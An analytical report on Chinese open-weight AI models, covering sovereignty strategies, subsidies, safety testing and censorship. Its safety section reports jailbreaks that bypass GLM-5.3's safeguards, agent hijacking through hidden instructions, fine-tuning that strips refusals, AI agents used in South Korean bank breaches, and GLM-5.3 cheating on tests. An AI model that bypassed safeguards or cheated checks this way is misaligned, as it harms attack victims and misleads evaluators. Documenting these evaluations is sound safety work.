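The simplest way for a country to reduce its dependence on any one supplier is to be able to use models from several, as AI Singapore does with SEA-LION. Ukraine chose Google's Gemma for its national language model. Ukraine's acting digital minister wrote in a foreword to the Tony Blair Institute's paper that sovereignty means "owning the adaptation layer", the work a country does to adapt someone else's weights.

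Governments can treat Chinese apps and Chinese weights differently. Italy's privacy regulator blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025 over its handling of personal data, but the order did not stop European hosts from running the weights. That month, India's finance ministry told staff not to use ChatGPT or DeepSeek on office computers, while the technology minister planned to host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers. These positions are consistent if the governments' main worry is where users' data goes.

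Britain has been under some pressure to choose between the United States and China. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) advises Britain not to follow if the United States tightens its restrictions on Chinese AI.

Some governments also fund their own models. In 2024 India approved an AI programme with a budget of about $1.25 billion, much of it for subsidised computing. The programme chose the start-up Sarvam to train a national model. The European Union helps to fund OpenEuroLLM, a €37.4 million project to build open models for European languages. The project's budget is about a fifth of the estimated cost of one frontier open-weight model.

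Using a mix of models doesn't remove other kinds of dependence. The Tony Blair Institute notes that chips, cloud services and basic software still come from a small number of companies and countries. A ministry that can switch between Qwen and Gemma may still need Nvidia's chips to run either, and the US government controls where Nvidia can sell its best chips.

### What China offers, and its reply to Washington

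China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) in July 2025, and Xi announced its 29 members a year later. Chatham House sees it as a way to counterbalance American influence over the world's AI rules. Anyone can already download Qwen, but membership can add training, computing power and a voice in setting standards.

The best Chinese models may not stay open. In his Shanghai speech, Xi called for openness but turned next to security and control. Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two.

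Chinese state media say American measures protect incumbents. China Daily's *Closed-model protection call due to anxiety of competition* (2026) accuses Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of using national security to defend a closed-source monopoly. Gao and Huang quote researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who think Washington wants a "chilling effect" because it cannot enforce a ban. The Chinese embassy in Washington said politicising technology would "only stifle global AI advances".

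Sacks and Stout make much the same argument in the United States, and it is partly right. Restrictions on Chinese models would help OpenAI and Anthropic whatever the officials' motives. But the House chairmen also want to fund free American models, which is unlikely to protect those two companies. Just Security points out that China's own market isn't very open either, because its government review also covers foreign models and includes content controls.

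### Whether matching subsidies are wasteful

Strategic trade theory predicts that when two governments subsidise the same product, the governments end up jointly worse off while buyers gain. Open models spread those gains unusually widely because users everywhere can benefit from one country's spending, which also means that much of the governments' combined spending can be unnecessary.

If ten governments each spent $200 million on a general-purpose model, most users would choose the best one or two, and much of the $2 billion would go to models that few people need. If they instead shared one $200 million model and each spent $20 million adapting it to local languages and laws, they would spend $400 million in total.

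The Tony Blair Institute similarly argues that building national models from scratch is an inefficient use of money because they soon fall behind. It recommends spending on datasets, tests and software that work with any model. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* proposes that middle-sized powers pool their money and talent in a shared open model. That would avoid much of the duplication, but the partners would have to agree on who controls training and which languages to prioritize.

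Some duplication among open models is worth paying for. If every strong open model came from China, a single export rule could cut off the supply of new ones. One good American or European alternative would greatly reduce that risk. A second would protect against the first developer losing interest, as Meta partly did, but a tenth would add very little.

Public money will probably do the most good where companies have little reason to spend their own. Amazon and Nvidia already have commercial reasons to release strong models, so a subsidy might just pay them for what they would have done anyway. Few companies have as much reason to publish their training data or to serve a language with few paying customers. Funding that work would help improve models for everyone, but it would do little to hold China back because Alibaba could use the results too.

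## Effects on safety practice

By the autumn of 2026, anyone could download a Chinese model with hacking abilities close to those that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release in April. Its developer can't take back the copies or monitor how people use them. There is much less evidence that Chinese releases have made other labs careless, and some Chinese labs have begun to test and delay their riskiest models.

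### What a developer gives up on release

A closed lab runs its model on its own computers, so it can screen requests, look for suspicious use, ban customers and withdraw the model. Anthropic says, however, that Chinese developers got around these controls with fraudulent accounts.

Most of these controls don't apply to copies of a model that people run from published weights. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai protected its GLM-5.3 model with systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and with training to refuse malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring run on Z.ai's servers, so people who download the weights don't get them. The effects of the training are in the weights, but anyone who has the weights can alter the model to remove its refusals. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that this costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

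Hosts can add their own filters, which would stop some misuse by their customers but not an attacker who rents chips and runs a private copy. If Z.ai found a dangerous flaw in GLM-5.3, it could publish a corrected version, but others could keep using the old one.

Outside tests are therefore most useful before the weights come out. CNAS's *Red Lines* (June 2026) criticized the US government for having published only three assessments of Chinese models, all weeks or months late. Officials have since worked faster, publishing their assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 four days before the planned release of its weights, although their assessment of GLM-5.3 came about three weeks after the weights.

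### What government testers found

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests what Chinese models can do and how readily they help with harmful requests. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model's weights and ran them on its own servers. In one test, ExploitBench, a model receives 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and must build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent, compared with 38 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 57 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had restricted in April.

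CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 with 30 openly malicious requests. The model refused most of them, even when testers used publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards. But it never refused any of the ten ExploitBench tasks, which resemble ordinary security work. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

GLM-5.2 did better at resisting hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent reads. None of the 31 public attacks that CAISI tried succeeded. In CAISI's 2025 tests, agents built on DeepSeek models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. The safeguards in Chinese models may be improving, although the two results come from different developers' models and different tests.

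CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then tested Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi scored 32 percent on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. Kimi never achieved the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, whereas the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

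The testers also had Kimi attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The network had no active defenders, who might have noticed and blocked the attack at a real company.

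Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company kept GLM-5.2's base model and made every improvement through further training. GLM-5.3's scores for building attacks more than doubled, and Z.ai wrote that the model's hacking ability grew "faster than we expected". Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, 日本時事新聞 reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

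Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete cyberattacks on its own. It succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Blanco (2026) in *GLM-5.3*. Simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude.

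Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so independent evidence matters. CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking, which supports Anthropic's findings about its abilities. The comparison with Claude's safeguards relies only on Anthropic's tests. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in separate tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed multi-stage attacks but also broke instructions and cheated to get correct answers. Cheating can inflate a model's scores.

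The table shows how far Chinese models lagged in these comparisons. The DeepSeek figure comes from Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

| Chinese model | Ability and tester | Comparable closed model | Approximate lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall, CAISI | American frontier | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Overall, CAISI | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
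| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking, CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Building attacks, Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 4 to 5 months |

UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed similarly to Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks, but only matched Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, on another measure. The lag was therefore four months on the first measure and seven on the second.

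### The South Korean bank breaches

In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into at least seven South Korean financial institutions and exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) describes this as the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. Demand deposits at the five largest banks fell 3 percent in 11 days, from 675.5 to 655.4 trillion won (Park, 2026, *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks*).

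The security company CrowdStrike traced the attack to ARTEX, a free Chinese tool that uses AI to test networks for weaknesses. According to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026), the attacker mainly used DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, along with GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. CrowdStrike has moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money, but it did not attribute the attack to any known group.

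A day before CrowdStrike published its report, Nathan Lambert of the ATOM Project argued that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3. The breaches weaken that argument only slightly, because GLM-5.3 played a supporting role and the main model was one of DeepSeek's cheaper ones. The attack may therefore not have needed abilities close to Mythos Preview's. If the attacker bought access to DeepSeek's model by the token, the release of its weights made no difference to the attack.

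The breaches show that weaker models can help people cause real damage, and that attackers combine open and closed products. Anthropic and xAI can ban the accounts involved and search their records for similar activity, but nobody can do that for a private copy of DeepSeek.

### The September advisory

US security agencies issued a joint advisory on 8 September that is mainly about the copying of American models, rather than the danger of using Chinese weights. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of "industrial-scale" distillation, in the words of WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They say these companies have extracted billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models'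 secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

A developer that distills Claude by training on its answers can copy some of Claude's skills, and possibly its habit of refusing some requests, but not the separate systems that Anthropic uses to screen requests. The advisory therefore gives a reason to expect dangerous skills to spread, but it isn't evidence that any particular Chinese model is unsafe.

### How long withholding a capability protects people

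At first, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August, so defenders had less than five months before anyone could download a similar model.

The value of that time depends on how fast defenders fix the flaws they find. Suppose attackers could exploit 10,000 flaws, and defenders fix 20 percent of the remaining ones each month. That leaves 6,400 flaws after two months, about 3,300 after five, and about 1,300 after nine. If the best open model is five months behind the closed one, withholding the closed model for longer does little to keep the remaining flaws from attackers.

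*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues that governments can no longer keep these abilities away from criminals and must prepare for attacks. "Moot" goes too far, because although withholding can't work permanently, a five-month head start in this example is long enough to fix about two-thirds of the flaws.

Z.ai also delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. At the same rate of repair, defenders could fix about a tenth of the flaws in two weeks if they had access to the model. A longer delay would help more, but another Chinese lab might release a similar model first.

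### Whether rivals lower their precautions

Several frontier labs have policies that let them relax their precautions if a competitor doesn't take similar ones. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 says the company may adjust its requirements when another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the chance of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

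Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause. Anthropic reasoned that if another developer was already creating a serious risk, Anthropic would add little to it. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also makes some protections depend on whether other developers adopt them.

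Closed labs that drop their safety filters because unfiltered open models already exist can together add a large risk. Suppose an unfiltered open model creates a 5 percent yearly chance of a serious attack, and each closed lab that drops its filters adds half a percentage point. One lab can reasonably call its own contribution small, but if six labs drop their filters, the chance rises to 8 percent.

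An open release should justify relaxing safeguards only for abilities that the open model already has. GLM-5.3 might give OpenAI a reason to worry less about helping someone do what Mythos Preview could do in April, but not about a model that can do far more. Open releases from developers behind the frontier could therefore weaken precautions for older abilities, while the case for controls would remain strongest at the frontier.

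So far there is little public sign that Chinese releases have triggered these clauses. OpenAI made its hacking model GPT-5.5-Cyber more permissive in June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), but the model's closest rival was also American, Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic became more cautious in at least one respect after GLM-5.3 came out, pausing the general release of new frontier models in November until its filters against misuse improved. Competition might still be affecting decisions that outsiders rarely see, such as how long labs test a model.

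### What followers mean for plans to slow down

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He also proposed a law under which labs might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

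Chinese developers could undermine both plans if they continued as before. According to Raschka's December figures, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind. If American labs made no progress for 90 days while Moonshot continued at its usual speed, the gap would shrink to three days.

But Moonshot's speed probably depends partly on American labs. If half of its progress came from copying or learning from their models, it would close only 45 days of the 93-day gap, leaving it 48 days behind. The real effect of Amodei's proposal should be smaller still, because a lab could continue other work during the waiting period. American labs also have stronger unreleased models, so their true lead is probably longer than 93 days.

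Stronger evidence that Chinese labs rely on distillation weakens the argument against American labs slowing down. People who say both that Chinese progress is mostly copied and that any American pause would give China the lead need to explain how Chinese labs would keep advancing with less to copy.

OpenAI's limits could miss abilities that models gain after base training. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If regulators measured this on the base model, before any further training, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 would get the same score, although GLM-5.3 is more than twice as good at building attacks. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan argued in December that such a limit would also push labs towards other kinds of training.

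Once weights are public, people other than the developer can train the model further. A limit on developers would therefore have to cover both the base model and what others might later add to it. It couldn't undo earlier releases, but it could prevent a more dangerous base model from becoming public. That would require China to participate, or at least its leading labs to make similar decisions.

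### Chinese rules, promises and tests

China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in China, so they may not cover a lab that only publishes weights. The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, warns that flaws in an open model can spread to products built on it and that criminals can adapt open models more easily. The framework also discusses the risk of losing control of AI, but it is guidance and doesn't require tests before release.

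Chinese companies have made voluntary promises as well. Z.ai was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories promised to define the risks they would consider intolerable and to publish their plans for avoiding them. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic commitments covering safety testing and transparency.

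The labs' safety reporting has improved unevenly. In its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek included safety tests and advised people who run the model themselves to add their own controls. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it published no results for hacking, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. Two months later it published hacking scores for GLM-5.3. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, approved security partners evaluated that model for Z.ai before it released the weights.

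Baptista and Chen reported that the consultancy Concordia AI considered this a sign that Chinese practice was becoming more sophisticated. The delay was a real precaution, since it gave partners time to prepare and had a commercial cost. Still, Anthropic later found the finished safeguards easy to get around, and stronger safeguards could not have stopped someone from altering the weights.

Independent graders have ranked Chinese labs below the leading American ones on safety. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and placed Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba in the D range, along with two American companies, Meta and xAI. These grades depend heavily on what companies publish, so they can miss private testing. They also predate GLM-5.3.

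The Chinese government has its own reasons to worry about open release. Attackers can use an open model against Chinese companies as well as American ones, and users can remove its censorship along with its other safeguards. In November 2026, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

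The essay doesn't set policy, and fear of losing control doesn't necessarily lead to closed weights. But the October draft of export controls, which would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code, also suggests that Beijing might restrict open models. If Beijing came to see strong open models mainly as a danger to itself, it would have a reason to restrict them regardless of American pressure.

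### The safety case for openness

Open weights allow outsiders to test a model without the developer's permission. CAISI could download GLM-5.2, run it on its own machines and check that the model reproduced Z.ai's published results. To measure the full abilities of American closed models, CAISI needed versions with the companies' system-level safeguards switched off. A university or a small country is much less likely to get that kind of access.

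Open weights also make some safety research possible. In 2025 researchers found that training a model to write insecure code could make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, a result known as emergent misalignment. Others reproduced it in several small open models, including Alibaba's Qwen, and looked inside them for the cause. An API that returns only text would have let them see the behaviour but not the internal changes behind it. Closed labs can do such research on their own models, but outside scientists usually can't check it.

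Openness also helps defenders in a crisis, as Hugging Face found when it used GLM-5.2 to analyse the July attack on its servers. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, an essay from DeepLearning.AI, uses this case to argue that open models make cyber defence easier. Fasano and colleagues also accept that GLM-5.3 can benefit defenders. Large companies could often arrange access to a restricted model, so small security teams and volunteers who maintain free software probably benefit most.

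Open weights also have a political benefit, because people who have downloaded them can keep working even if a company or government wants them to stop. Anthropic's customers could not do this in June. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that export controls and restricted releases could concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies while leaving software just as vulnerable.

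Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* observes that open-weight AI is outside central control by design. This independence protects dissidents and small hospitals, but also criminals such as extortionists. Whether the benefits outweigh the harms depends on the capability. For translation, openness does far more good than harm. For cyberattacks, both attackers and defenders gain, and the result depends on whether defenders can fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. The case for withholding is stronger for biological weapons, because defenders can't protect people's bodies as quickly as they can fix software.

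Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* fairly points out that many earlier warnings concerned hypothetical risks, but it also accepts that a Mythos-level open model is a more difficult case. Critics of openness were wrong to treat every capable model as a disaster, but the lack of a disaster after GPT-4 doesn't show that stronger models will be equally harmless.

### Telling a safety problem from a sales argument

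American labs have a commercial interest in restricting free competitors. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes the Trump administration's threatened measures as a way to protect investment in American frontier models. The labs' warnings could still be true, and so could Nvidia's defence of open weights, even though Nvidia has an interest in selling chips. Some kinds of evidence would help more than questioning either side's motives.

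If Chinese releases are eroding safety norms, labs can be expected to shorten tests or drop safeguards soon after a comparable open model appears, mainly for the abilities that model has. OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment, which would create a public record for checking this. A lab that relaxed its rules before any open model caught up would more likely be responding to another closed lab.

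Incident records could show whether open weights make attacks worse. Investigators would need to establish which models an attacker used, whether the attacker ran private copies, and whether a closed model would have refused the same work. CrowdStrike's list of models in the Korean case is a good start, but it doesn't show what the attacker would have done without DeepSeek. A rise in attacks using private copies without a similar rise in attacks through closed services would be much stronger evidence.

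The range of models a proposed rule covers also helps show whether its purpose is safety. A rule that requires tests above a certain level of hacking ability would apply to Amazon's Ergo as well as to GLM-5.3. A ban on Chinese weights alone would leave equally dangerous American weights online, so it would be hard to justify on safety grounds unless officials could show a risk specific to the Chinese models. Anthropic's call for tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, fits a safety purpose better than a national ban does, although expensive tests could still keep small developers out.

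## Which political and moral values the models carry

Chinese models reflect the Chinese government's limits on political discussion, most clearly when the subject is China. American models also have slants, and both answer differently in different languages. Some slant remains when other people host or retrain a model. But market share alone doesn't determine whose values spread, because most use has nothing to do with politics and anyone can alter open weights.

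### How values get into a model

A model can express values by refusing a political question, leaving out part of the answer, or answering in full but favouring one side. It can also judge whether something is right or wrong, or make choices the user never asked about, such as which organisation to recommend.

Some of these values come from the text used in training. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a public collection of 189 million Chinese-language documents for passages that matched news scripted or selected by the Chinese state. They found 3.1 million matching documents, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, nearly a quarter matched. Only 12 percent of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer that blocked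 those sites would still collect most of the material.

Researchers tested the effect of news articles scripted by the Chinese government by training Meta's Llama 2 further on them. After 6,400 articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. After 64,000 articles, its answer to whether China was an autocracy had changed from yes to no.

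Developers then train the model on examples of good answers and reward it for giving similar ones. During this stage, they usually teach it what to refuse. China's 2023 rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites separatism or harms the nation's image. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5 percent of a second set, which includes questions about China's political system and history. Developers therefore have a reason to teach approved answers as well as refusals.

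Companies can also filter political requests and answers on their own servers, but as with safety filters, these don't come with downloaded weights.

### Refusals and official narratives

Chinese and American models differ most clearly in how they handle Chinese politics. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions on the subject to nine models from 2023 and 2025, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused 10 to 60 percent of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36 percent. The five American models refused less than 3 percent of the time.

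Chinese models also gave some false answers. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models.

The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so weaker technology can't fully explain it. The Chinese model that refused least was the only one released before the 2023 rules took effect. That fits with regulation having increased refusals, but the evidence is only one model.

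Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, isolated the effect of the subject more precisely by writing requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changing only the city names and the word for the government. The table shows how often models refused in English.

| Developers | Request about China | Request about a foreign democracy | Request about a fictional place |
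| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese (four models) | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American (four models) | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city but refused to help with the same petition in China.

The Chinese models refused 59.7 percent of requests to organise people, compared with 32.6 percent of requests that only expressed an opinion. They even refused 53.7 percent of requests to organise support for a government. Earlier research found that Chinese internet censorship was similarly stricter about collective action than about criticism. But the models blocked a broader range of content than the censors did, refusing 42 percent of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone.

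In Chinese, the gap between requests about China and those about a foreign country shrank from 62 points to about 20. One reason is that the models often avoided helping without openly refusing, for instance by directing the user to official channels, which a test that counts only refusals would miss. They did this in 23 percent of their Chinese answers and 2 percent of their English ones.

In a separate test of harmful requests, Liu and colleagues compared how much more often each group of models refused political requests than other kinds, and found no statistically significant difference between the groups. The earlier results therefore don't show that Chinese models are stricter about politics everywhere. Liu and colleagues also counted blocks by a developer's platform as refusals, so someone running downloaded weights might see fewer refusals.

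CAISI also measures how often a model's answers agree with official Chinese talking points. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, Moonshot's model agreed with about 26 percent of them in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. In CAISI's earlier tests, DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*.

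The evidence is mixed on CNAS's claim that Chinese systems' ideological alignment with the Party is deepening with every new model. Kimi K2 Thinking was about as censored in Chinese as a DeepSeek model released six months earlier. But DeepSeek's R1 scored 0 out of 10 in Chinese on a test about Taiwan's sovereignty in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), while an earlier DeepSeek model scored 5. Taiwan's status is disputed, so a low score partly measures disagreement with the test's author.

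Some censorship works by omission, which is harder to notice than a refusal or a slogan. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared DeepSeek's written reasoning with its final answers. DeepSeek rarely refused outright, but its answers often left out material that had appeared in the reasoning, particularly about governance, civil rights and public mobilisation.

### The slant in American models

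American models also learn from Chinese state media, because their developers train them on text from the same internet. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 questions about Chinese politics in Chinese and English, translated the answers into one language, and showed them without labels to research assistants, who judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to the Chinese government 75 percent of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they chose the Chinese-language answer about half the time, as they would by chance.

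The pattern extends beyond China. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, GPT and Claude models tended to describe governments with tighter media control more favourably in the local language than in English. A repeat of the test with newer models found the same pattern. This is a correlation, and other differences between the countries could explain part of it, but the Llama experiment shows that state-scripted text can have this effect.

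American models sometimes follow foreign speech laws too. Meta's Oversight Board asked ten models, most of them American, to write political criticism and make protest flyers. On average, they refused 34 percent of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 percent about five freer ones (Osmonbekov 2026, *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*). Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer criticising Xi Jinping but made all five criticising Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused no requests about any country, so developers can evidently avoid such refusals.

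The models' internal activity also shows evidence of national slant. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared this activity across models and found a pattern linked to Chinese government positions in versions of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, and another linked to American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama.

### Moral judgements and practical choices

Tests based on opinion surveys produce different results from tests of censorship. In 2023 Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model questions from international surveys on politics, religion and morality. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. In a 2024 study, Yan Tao and colleagues compared five GPT models with survey data from 107 countries and territories and found that the models' values resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant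 European countries.

Chinese models may not hold very different values from American ones. In 2025 Nicholas Sukiennik and colleagues tested ten models, including Chinese ones, against the cultural values of 20 countries. Regardless of origin, the models matched American values better than Chinese values, probably because all large developers train on a great deal of English text. A Chinese model can therefore follow the Chinese government's position on Taiwan and still give fairly American answers about family or work.

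These studies reduce values to multiple-choice answers or numerical scores, and a model may behave differently when someone asks for real advice. A single instruction can also shift the default answers, which suggests that they aren't deeply fixed. When Tao and colleagues told the newer GPT models to answer like a person from a particular country, the models' answers moved closer to that country's values for 71 to 81 percent of countries.

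Political training can affect practical work such as writing code. In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious security flaws 19 percent of the time in response to ordinary requests. The rate rose to 27 percent when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suspected an accidental side effect of political training rather than deliberate sabotage. It tested the downloaded weights, so filters on DeepSeek's website could not have caused the difference.

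A model's recommendations can also be slanted. In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues asked the online version of Moonshot's Kimi for Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Kimi's first suggestion was always a study tour run by two Chinese universities, one of which has worked with the Xinjiang authorities on publicity abroad. Requests for Tibetan or Taiwanese programmes produced several international options. A user would probably take the suggested study tour as ordinary advice.

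### What changes when someone else hosts the model

Running a model outside China removes the developer's filters. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) asked eight chatbots and models 100 questions on topics sensitive in China and measured how much each one's answers differed from the others'. DeepSeek-R1 stood out on DeepSeek's own website, but the copy hosted by Amazon did not. The test measures average differences, so the Amazon copy could still be slanted on particular questions.

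Colville and colleagues found the opposite for Kimi K2 Thinking. The copy on Hugging Face followed official narratives on Xinjiang, Taiwan and religious freedom, while Moonshot's international website gave balanced answers to some of the same questions. They think the main reason is that the website could search the internet and cite groups such as Human Rights Watch. The website also cut off some answers partway through, probably because of a filter. A foreign host that downloads Kimi does not get the search tool or any such filter, but can add its own.

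### What survives retraining

Removing refusals is fairly easy. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 retrained to discuss subjects censored in China. Perplexity had experts identify about 300 such subjects and compiled 40,000 prompts about them. It reported that the new model answered sensitive questions fully and reasoned as well as the original.

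Removing slant is harder than removing refusals, since a model can answer every question and still favour official accounts. Colville and colleagues report that "uncensored" versions of DeepSeek still favoured those accounts. A developer has to find the affected subjects first, and few foreign companies know enough about Chinese politics to do that well.

Training a model on a Chinese model's answers seems less risky than building on its weights. The American company CTGT used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach financial reasoning to OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. It then compared the models on 152 pairs of prompts, each with one question about China and a similar one about another country. The company's founder, cgorlla, reports in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it* that DeepSeek's treatment of the two kinds of question differed by 45 points on a 100-point scale,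 while the retrained models stayed within one point of the American originals.

The test was easy to pass. The training examples contained nothing sensitive about China, and earlier research suggests that hidden traits transfer between models mainly when they share the same starting weights. The test also covered only one pairing of models, as Albergotti (2026) notes in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. DeepSeek itself built six smaller versions of R1 on Qwen and Llama, and not all of them are free of censorship. *R1dacted* (2025) tested all six on 10,030 prompts and shows one refusing a sensitive question.

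Most companies that adopt Qwen train Alibaba's weights further for a particular job, so they keep whatever that training doesn't change. Colville and colleagues give two examples from Asia:

- Abeja, a Japanese company with a government grant to develop models, built one on Qwen2.5. When asked in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, the model listed the allegations alongside China's denials. In one answer it said that Alibaba had developed it and that it was inclined to support the Chinese government's position.
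- NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot for Muslim users, is built on DeepSeek's V3. In Malay and Indonesian, it mentioned only positive aspects of China's international reputation. Its answers on gay rights also changed with the language. In English it stressed the suffering of gay people, while in Malay and Indonesian it told them to reform themselves.

The second answer on gay rights probably reflects the Islamic scholarship that the developer used, and can't have come from Beijing's rules on political content. This means that retraining can add strong local values while leaving the older slant in place.

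The nonprofit Sunbird AI built Sunflower on Qwen3 with the Ugandan government. When the China Media Project questioned the model in Luganda, its answers about Taiwan were balanced, but its answers about human rights repeated official Chinese arguments. Asked why Ugandan members of parliament earn so much, Sunflower answered that they worked hard and the country needed to attract talent, whereas Alibaba's Qwen models describe the salaries as controversial. This difference could equally come from a shortage of critical text in Luganda or from government instructions.

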